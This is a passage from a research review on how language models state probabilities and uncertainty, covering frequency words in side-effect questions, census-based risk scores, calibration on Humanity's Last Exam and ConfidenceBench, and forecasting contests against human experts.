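Andreadis and colleagues found that answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common" across the studies that reported individual answers. In two large studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of answers were outside the official range, and this happened more often with the labels for rarer events.

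When the chatbots could answer as they liked, most of them usually gave no number. ChatGPT left it out of 93.5% of its replies, Gemini 93.0%, Grok 76.1% and Claude 30.9%. A severe condition roughly tripled the odds of getting no number, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.6. Claude gave no number in 43% of its replies to anxious questions, which implies about 19% for calm ones. Replies to anxious questions were 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

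The patients with the most reason to want a number were therefore the least likely to get one, although most people in 10 of the 12 groups in the review preferred numbers, alone or with words. But withholding a number can be better than giving a bad one. ChatGPT's 38.5% for "common", for example, would be seriously wrong for a patient with a European leaflet.

When chatbots had to give a number, severity and anxious wording also changed it significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. None of these changes can be right under the European definition, because "common" covers the same range for a headache as for a heart attack. Severity affects people's estimates too. Their average for "common" was 50.5% for mild events and 43.1% for severe ones.

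### Choosing a word for a countable share

Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4's readings of probability words with a survey. They also ran a second experiment that starts from data, unlike the side-effect test, which starts from a word. In one prompt, they gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights, or 60%, are below 99.

The model picks one of five phrases, each with a range that the researchers fixed beforehand. "Almost certainly" covers everything above 92%, "likely" 61–92%, "maybe" 41–61%, "unlikely" 13–41% and "almost certainly not" anything lower. The correct answer for 60% is therefore "maybe", by one percentage point. Tang and colleagues wrote 360 such prompts by varying the topic, the spread of the numbers, the interval and whether the model had three phrases to choose from or five. They scored the answers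 on four measures:

| Measure | What the model has to do | Would always answering "maybe" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise consistency | Choose mirrored phrases for opposite events, such as "likely" for below 99 and "unlikely" for above 99 | Yes |
| Monotonicity consistency | Never move to a more probable phrase as the threshold drops from 99 to 96, 93, 89 and 80 | Yes |
| Empirical consistency | Choose the phrase whose range contains the share in the sample | Only if the share is 41–61% |
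| Empirical monotonicity consistency | Between neighbouring thresholds, change phrase in the same direction as the correct phrase, or keep it if the correct phrase stays the same | Only if the correct phrase stays the same |

The two empirical measures require a known correct probability, and a model that always answers "maybe" fails many of their items. Pair-wise and monotonicity consistency don't require one, because they test only whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

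GPT-4 did much better than random choice on all four measures but scored well below perfect on most of them. Its near-perfect monotonicity score was misleading because it often kept the same phrase when the threshold and the share changed. Its score was much lower on the empirical version of that measure. When it had five phrases to choose from instead of three, its answers to opposite events matched more often, but it chose the correct phrase less often.

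In another version of each prompt, Tang and colleagues told GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a phrase. This step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain only in empirical consistency, and the gain was small (0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the topic). Counting the heights more carefully may produce a better number, but the model still has to choose a phrase for it.

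The fixed ranges also make the test stricter than it looks. Eight of the 20 heights are below 96, so the share is 40% and the correct phrase is "unlikely". Someone who fits a bell curve to the same heights gets about 42%, and would be marked wrong for answering "maybe". The researchers drew the heights from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives a value below 99 about 46% of the time, not 60%. The share in the sample is known exactly, but with 20 observations it is only a rough estimate of the chance for the next specimen.

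At least one model newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, is much better at this kind of task. In 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions, each made up of 100 numbers scattered around a known probability between 5% and 95%, and had them choose one of seven phrases for each prediction. Their main score is based on how often the stronger phrase went to the higher probability when two cases received different phrases, with points deducted if a model left some phrases unused. A model that used all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, an open model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba scored 0.78, and the other seven models scored between 0.18 and 0.70. GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrase every time it saw the same probability.

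The main score used by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues is based on order, so they also compared each choice with a reference value for the phrase, drawn from published scales including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most other models by 24 to 41. The models tended to choose phrases that were too strong. Some error is unavoidable because seven phrases have to cover ten levels of probability. With the midpoints of the IPCC's ranges as reference values, the best possible choices would still be off by about 6 points.

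GPT-5.4's choices are close to correct by an official scale, but most readers' estimates fall outside the IPCC's ranges when they have no guide. Readers without a guide would therefore misunderstand a model that follows the IPCC's scale perfectly, just as they misunderstand a leaflet that correctly calls a 5% risk "common".

The models also had to say how certain each prediction was, based on how tightly its 100 numbers clustered. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, or 0.57 when the researchers measured the clustering differently. All nine models relied on moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data looked like.

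### Numerical estimates and census records

In the sampling tests, the prompt contains all the information the model needs. Population data can be used to test whether a model learned real frequencies in training. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 respondents to a US Census Bureau survey, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts do not settle the answer, so even an ideal model should often give a probability far from 0 or 100%, whereas a model that has learned the answer to an exam question should give that answer a probability of 100%.

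Cruz and colleagues obtained each probability in two ways. They labelled the two answers A and B and took the model's probabilities for those tokens, and they separately asked the model to write a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for three models trained, like chatbots, to follow instructions. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities separate people who earn more than $50,000 from those who earn less.

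| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, written number | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

All three language models rank people by income well, but their token probabilities are far too extreme. Asking the models to write the probability as a number reduces the calibration error for all three, though only slightly for Llama. For comparison, a conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE that rounded to zero.

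Instruction training seems to cause the extreme token probabilities. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average before instruction training and overconfident by 22 points after it, with no change in AUROC. Cruz and colleagues also gave Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller relative of Mixtral 8x22B, only a person's race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income. The instruction-trained version gave less extreme probabilities than it did with more facts, but they were still much more spread out than those of the version without instruction training.

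Calibration also differed between racial groups. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities 17 points lower on average than it gave Asian people. Most of the other models showed smaller differences, and some models without instruction training had the opposite bias. On each of the five prediction tasks Cruz and colleagues used, at least one model was very well calibrated, but it was not the same model each time. A user therefore cannot know which model to trust on a new question without some data to check it against.

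Later work supports the distinction between ranking and calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model on 31 datasets and found that they often ranked cases well but misjudged the size of the risk. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o's token probabilities for the racial group of Florida voters. Their ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the standard method, which uses census tables. A simple classifier trained on labels from a language model had an ECE of 0.03, so the labels contained better information about frequencies than the token probabilities did.

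### Asking for the frequency itself

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models know how common something, such as diabetes, is among a particular group of people. They used ten US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, jobs and crime. In one format they asked about an individual ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and measured the token probabilities of the answers. In another they asked for the probability and offered ranges five percentage points wide as answer choices.

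The score is 100 if the model's answers are indistinguishable from the survey and 0 if they are no better than an uninformed guess. For a yes-or-no question, the guess is either 50% for every group or the more common answer with certainty, whichever is closer to the data. If 20% of a group has used a drug, the better guess is 0%, which is off by 20 points. A model that estimates 30% is off by half as much and scores 50. A model that estimates 45% is off by more than the guess and scores 0.

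Among open models, the best average scores on questions about individuals were 22 when one characteristic defined the group and 17 when two to five did. Asking for a probability raised these averages to 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better on a selection of the harder tasks, but no model clearly beat a method that gives every group the average for the whole population. That method scored 46. With web search, GPT-4.1 still scored 0 on all 11 tasks where it had scored 0 without it.

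These results look much worse than GPT-4o mini's ECE of 0.05 on income, but the tasks, models and measures all differ. If a model assigns a probability of 30% to two groups of equal size whose real rates are 20% and 40%, the errors cancel and ECE is zero. Plečko and colleagues compare each group with its own rate, so they count both errors.

The paper's abstract concludes that language models "do not contain knowledge" of these distributions, which is too strong a claim about models that scored well above zero. Knowing the population average is also a big advantage when groups differ little. Still, a model that is no more accurate than the average adds nothing for someone who wants a figure for people like them.

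In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) chose questions whose answers are unlikely to have been published. They combined random conditions to define 178 averages, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to express their uncertainty about each average as a probability distribution. Renda and colleagues compared the centre of each distribution with an estimate from a few random records in the dataset behind that average.

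o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of those about company finance and 37% of those about jobs. Against 30 records, it was closer for 38%, 51% and 9%. Combining the model's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in each dataset, so the model's knowledge is useful if some data are available.

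The distributions were not well calibrated. For every type of model, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the distribution more than the expected 25% of the time, so the models tended to overestimate. In the finance data, even for the best models, an interval had to extend well over two standard deviations on either side of the central estimate to capture 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated bell curve. The models' uncertainty was a useful guide to their errors in the health data but not reliably in the other two datasets. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

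### What known frequencies leave out

A survey can supply frequencies only for groups defined by the characteristics it records. Plečko and colleagues describe a 45-year-old woman who is always tired and asks for the baseline probability that she has diabetes, given her age, sex, weight and smoking. The survey gives the rate among women with those characteristics, but the rate among those who are also tired enough to ask may be higher. A model that matched the survey exactly could still give her too low a probability.

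Adding characteristics brings the group closer to the person but leaves fewer people in it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which takes its diabetes probabilities from a US health survey, requires at least 100 respondents for each combination of characteristics. If 15% of 100 respondents have diabetes, the standard error is still about 3.6 percentage points. Most of these tests use only US data, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer models or other countries.

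Calibrated probabilities can also lead to wrong conclusions in further calculations. The classifier that predicted voters' racial group, with an ECE of 0.03, was meant to help estimate differences between groups. The intervals it produced contained the true difference in only five of twelve comparisons of turnout and income, and in none of the six comparisons of party registration.

The population tests require a number or a choice from a list, so no reader has to interpret the result. Ordinary replies may not include a number. In the side-effect study, three of the four chatbots usually gave one only when they had to. A patient who receives only words has to guess the frequency, even if the model could have stated it accurately.

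## Benchmarks and forecasting contests: stated percentages against outcomes

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no official definition or census record to supply the correct probability, so nobody knows it in advance. Researchers can still check a model's percentages by comparing many of them with what turned out to be true. They do this with exam questions and forecasts of real events.

### Grading percentages with an answer key

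The researcher asks the model for an answer and the percentage probability that it is right. A person or a program then marks each answer right or wrong. To draw a calibration curve, the researcher groups the answers by stated percentage and plots each group's share of right answers against its average stated percentage. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

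Scoring details, such as how to treat a model's refusals to answer, can change the result. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts each refusal as a random guess among four options with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is.

### Early results and the effect of later training

The models tested from 2022 to 2024 have all since been replaced by newer ones. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after answering addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several acceptable answers, the average gap between stated percentage and accuracy was 16 points, about half what a constant percentage would have given. On multiplication and division, the gap was 19 points, which was larger than a constant percentage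 would have given.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) examined token probabilities instead of stated percentages. Those of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, its largest at the time, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A version further trained on human preferences looked much less calibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

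OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known example of calibration getting worse in the later stages of training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's token probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after those stages. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3 70B on census questions.

The two stages of training reward different things. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of questions of a certain kind and B to the other 30%. In the first stage, a model that gives A the probability $x$ has an expected loss of

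$$-0.7\ln x - 0.3\ln(1-x)$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.7$, the true frequency. If later training simply gives one point for a right answer, the expected reward is $0.7x + 0.3(1-x)$. That keeps rising with $x$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, and the token probability moves towards 1 although A is still right only 70% of the time. Real post-training is more complicated than this, but the example shows why a token probability can stop being an estimate of accuracy.

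Percentages that the model writes in its reply can avoid this effect. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions and found that the written percentages were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), however, Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested were overconfident and mostly wrote percentages between 80 and 100, in multiples of five. GPT-4's average AUROC was about 0.63, so its percentages were only somewhat better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

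Newer training methods that reward only correct answers do not reliably improve the calibration of stated percentages, though rewards that also score the percentage do better. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, with a reward for correctness alone. On maths benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. On general questions, which were unlike the training problems, accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

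### Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration errors for recent models come mostly from very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another language model compares the answer with the key. The Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a version of calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging them:

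$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k)^2}$$

With the same bins, this is never lower than ECE, and it gives large gaps more weight. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from February 2026, including these:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
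| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

The sum in the last column is the highest average confidence compatible with the other two figures. If a model gives similar percentages for nearly all its answers, the sum is also close to its actual average confidence. Gemini's calibration error is 33 points lower than Llama's, but its sum is higher, so its error is probably lower because it answers more questions correctly, not because it states lower confidence.

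By late 2026 the model at the top of the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. The average confidence of the model with an error of 20 was at most 67%, so at least one model can state confidence well below 100% on these questions. The earliest models on the leaderboard had accuracies below 10% and errors above 80.

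Part of the error comes from how the organisers chose the questions. A question went to human review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance), and only 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and gets 200 of them wrong. On a test made up of only those 200 questions, the same model would have a calibration error of 80 points, because it would give 80% to answers that are always wrong. The filter affects newer models less because they were not used in it, but the same questions may still mislead them.

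Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence is then counted as a confident error. The encyclopedia article cites a FutureHouse investigation suggesting that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and retested models. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full set and from 74 to 45 on the revised questions, where its accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. The model was still badly overconfident after the corrections.

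### Questions written to test confidence

Test designers can choose questions without filtering for those that models get wrong. ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores for the 15 models, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

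The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating "82.7%" for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating "70.5%" for every answer. The volunteer's actual percentages halved that score, while Gemini's reduced its score by only 28%. Their final scores are almost equal because Gemini got more answers right and the volunteer was better at judging which answers to trust.

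More reasoning went with better scores in this test, up to a point. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but scored 0.121 with high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, despite being one of the newest models, because it was severely overconfident about spatial questions and exact wording.

### Why the percentages cluster

Dai and Wang found that many models use only a small part of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception on ConfidenceBench, where its percentages covered the full range. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its percentages more widely. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from each of three small open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses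 had a confidence below 0.5. Confidence was just as concentrated at high values when the answer was wrong.

Language models probably favour multiples of five because people round their probabilities. "85%" is far more common in the training text than "83%", so a model will tend to write it. If the model always picks the most probable continuation, it won't write the less common numbers, even where it gives them some probability.

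The high values have several possible causes. People usually write down an answer when they think they know it, so percentages written next to answers tend to be high. Raters may also prefer confident replies. Some low values are also illogical when the options are fixed, because the most likely of $k$ options must have a probability of at least $1/k$. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer, for example, should never be below 50%. Open maths questions have no such minimum, so 10% can be a sensible confidence in the best answer available.

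Training can leave a model's stated percentages clustered even when the reward penalises overconfidence, because the model learns only from the responses it produces. If it writes "95%" almost every time and "40%" once in a thousand tries, training has few chances to reinforce "40%", even when that answer would receive a higher reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of this process, that the training update towards or away from each value is at most proportional to how often the model already writes it. After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

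The prompt can also make stated confidences cluster at a particular value. The ConfidenceBench prompt explains that 25 stands for a random guess among four options, and many answers have a confidence of exactly 25%. Strong models gave that number on questions about unknowable facts even though they chose the right option far more than a quarter of the time. The instruction was reasonable, but following it made them underconfident.

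### Events that have not happened yet

A model's training data may include the answers to exam questions, in which case the test measures memory. Forecasting questions, such as who will win next month's election, avoid this problem because the outcome isn't known yet. They test whether a model can judge uncertainty from incomplete evidence, which is closer to what users want when they ask about the future.

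The safest procedure is to collect forecasts before the events happen. To save time, many researchers instead use events that have already happened, but only after the model's training data ends. This is less safe, because the stated end date may be inexact and a web search can reveal the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines these problems in forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed.

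The forecasts in that study were too low on average, unlike the high percentages that models give their own answers. Claude's averaged 66% and GPT-5.5's 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. DeepSeek's model gave a forecast of 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. When the researchers ran it six times on a subset of the trials, its forecast jumped between 0 and 100 for about a fifth of that subset. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 for always forecasting the base rate. A standard correction that made its percentages less extreme improved the score to 0.148, so the extreme numbers contained useful information.

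Researchers can check a model's forecasts of its own performance in the same way. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempted them. Its estimates for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its AUROC was still 0.71, because it solved three of the eight conjectures with estimates in the 80s and two of the 42 with estimates in the 50s. A mathematician could use the percentages to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

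A gap of 50 points is obvious even with 87 cases, but detecting smaller errors takes many more outcomes. With 300 forecasts spread over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.06 on average. Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones, since one surprise can decide several at once.

### A prediction-market test and a confusing prompt

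Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, are a convenient source of questions. The market defines in advance what counts as "yes", and the price serves as a human forecast for comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the US market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse.

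The prompt's wording may explain much of this difference more simply. It called for a yes-or-no answer, then the probability that the answer is "yes", so a model that gives "no" a 90% probability should write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote only one number below 50, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead. If so, when it correctly answered "no" and wrote 90, the calibration analysis treated that as a 90% probability of "yes".

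| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published ECE | Confidence in own answer minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |

Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers, and Claude has by far the lowest ECE. The last column avoids the confusion by counting both 10% and 90% as 90% confidence in the model's own answer. By this measure, all five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer an outlier.

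Nel reports that GPT-5.2 was right 33.7% of the time when it stated 90% or more, but that figure is the share of those events that happened, not the share of its answers that were right. Other figures in the paper imply that about 72% of its answers at this level were right, so the model was overconfident by roughly 24 points rather than 62. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that reasoning harms calibration, and the GPT-5 results on ConfidenceBench suggest the opposite.

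Even Claude's 0.120 is partly noise, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same percentages would normally score about 0.06. Its clearest failure was at the top of the scale, where it gave 20 events an average probability of 95% and 14 of them happened.

### Calibration when the model can see the market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which models made forecasts before the outcomes were known. The test covered 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, and 72,136 yes-or-no markets linked to those events. Every model received the same news summaries and current market prices. The researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome, when access to the latest news matters more than judgement.

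| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

These models date from 2025, and the errors are much smaller than those on HLE. This doesn't mean the models judge the future better than their own exam answers, because the events, unlike HLE's questions, weren't chosen on the basis that models had got them wrong. The prices also gave every model a reasonable probability to start from. Models did worse without the prices and the news.

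ECE and Brier score rank the forecasters differently. Llama 4 Scout has a lower ECE than the market but a clearly worse Brier score, because its forecasts distinguish less well between events that happen and events that don't. Claude Sonnet 4 has the best ECE of the six but the fourth-best Brier score.

*CHAIN* (2026) presents a method that supplements a model's forecast with a map of causes and dates. It reports separately the calibration and resolution terms that the Brier score combines. Compared with asking the model directly, the method reduced the calibration term from 0.045 to 0.014 and raised resolution from 0.028 to 0.047. By the score's three-part formula, about three fifths of the total improvement came from better calibration and the rest from better resolution.

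### Contests between bots and professional forecasters

Contests also report an overall score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which bots built on language models compete with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

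On a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the two teams is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a probability about 0.3% lower than the Pros'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' score was −20.03, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower, and in spring 2026 it was −1.25. The bots have clearly improved, but the summer result is not proof of equality. The spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

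The team forecasts were also produced quite differently from a chatbot's reply. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. According to Metaculus, the bot that won in spring runs several searches and combines repeated forecasts before submitting one. Metaculus's own bots use simpler methods, but their prompt still includes instructions to describe a way the event could happen and a way it could fail to happen, and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer contest.

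A forecaster can match another's score without being calibrated. Suppose one forecaster always says 70% or 30%, and events happen exactly that often, giving a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 95% or 5% and is on the right side 77% of the time. The second forecaster is overconfident by 18 points but separates likely from unlikely events better, and also scores 0.21. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but the same trade-off exists. Under that score, the overconfident forecaster would have to be on the right side 81% of the time to match the first. Parity with the Pros therefore shows that the bots' forecasts are about as good overall, but not whether events the bots put at 90% happen 90% of the time.

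ForecastBench, another ongoing contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above their median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

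The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever they move, even when the market is overreacting to news.

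*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench entrants' results on market questions with the market prices they had been given. Among entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant that copies a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated too, but its percentages would be little evidence of how it would do on a question that no market covers, such as whether a particular patient's treatment will work.

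Other comparisons still favour people. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the human baseline had a Brier score of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.96, well ahead of the language models, whose stated probabilities were overconfident. These scores cannot be compared directly with those on ForecastBench because the questions differ.

### What is lost by rounding a forecast to a word

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost when a forecaster reports a good percentage as a word. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme whose volunteers predicted political and economic events in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They sorted the forecasts into categories like those that intelligence agencies use, replaced each forecast with its category's midpoint, and recalculated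 the Brier scores.

Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The loss was small for the average forecaster on a scale with seven categories, but larger for the best forecasters and for scales with only two or three categories. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

The formula for the expected Brier score explains the pattern. If a calibrated forecaster's probability is $p$ and the category's midpoint is $m$, rounding adds $(m-p)^2$ to the expected score. For forecasts spread evenly over a category of width $w$, the average addition is

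$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

Rounding accurate forecasts to the midpoint of a category raises the expected Brier score, a measure of squared error, by 0.002 with seven equal categories, 0.009 with three and 0.021 with two, if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Skilled forecasters lose more accuracy because they can often justify probabilities close to 0 or 100%. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. Rounding that forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories, makes the score 38% worse.

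Replacing a language model's percentages with words loses precision only if the percentages were precise. When a model writes "100" for most of its answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's test, replacing the number with "almost certain" loses very little information.

The calculation also assumes that every reader takes the word to mean the middle of its category. If readers disagree about "likely" as much as the respondents in Kucharski's survey did, their disagreement adds about 0.01 to their expected Brier score, about six times as much as rounding to a seven-word scale adds.

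## Benchmarks: hedging words against correct answers

Researchers test the calibration of a word such as "likely" by looking up a number for it in a table, and their choice of table affects the result. Suppose a model calls 100 answers "likely" and gets 80 right. If the researcher uses the median from Kucharski's survey, 75%, the calibration error is 0.05. With the 65.5% that Duan and colleagues compiled from older studies, it is 0.145. If the table instead records how often this model has been right when it used the word, the error is zero.

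| Source of the number for each word | What a large calibration error means |
|---|---|
| People's readings | Someone who takes the word in its usual sense gets the wrong probability |
| The model's own readings | The number the model gives for the word differs from how often it is right |
| The model's record on earlier questions | The word no longer goes with the same accuracy |

Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that most used only numbers. The papers that scored words took each word's numerical value from surveys of people or from the researchers' own judgement. When Ulmer and colleagues analysed five commercial models, they found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some settings, stronger wording always went with right answers and weaker wording with wrong ones. In others, the models were right more often when they sounded less sure.

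### Scoring words by what people mean

Duan and colleagues drew their 115 expressions from three studies and a review that pooled many others. The sources had measured different things, so the researchers had to convert some of the figures. They kept average probabilities as they were, took the midpoint where a study gave a range, and rescaled seven-point confidence ratings to run from 0 to 1. A rating of six therefore became 83%, although the person who gave it never stated a probability.

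Mixing sources produced some odd rankings. The table puts "absolutely certain" (0.92) below "certain" (0.962), and "quite probable" (0.60) below "probable" (0.682). The number of ratings per expression ranges from 27 to 2,663.

The researchers then gave models sets of questions with known answers. In the prompt, they listed the expressions and told the model to work them naturally into its reply. If a reply contained several expressions, the researchers averaged their values to get the reply's confidence, because earlier research suggests that listeners do roughly the same. The test therefore measures how models hedge when told to, and a model that was certain of an answer still had to use an expression from the list.

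With the human table, the words predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. AUROC there was 0.41, meaning that the model tended to use more confident wording for wrong answers than for right ones. On the science exam questions in SciQ, GPT-4o's words predicted correctness better than two measures of its internal confidence, by about five points of AUROC.

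This result is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4o makes few mistakes on school maths. If it got 95% of the 1,000 test questions right, there would be only 50 wrong answers, and 0.41 would be about two standard errors below the chance level of 0.5. The human table may have failed here, but a different set of 50 mistakes could have given a result close to chance.

### A table fitted to the model's own record

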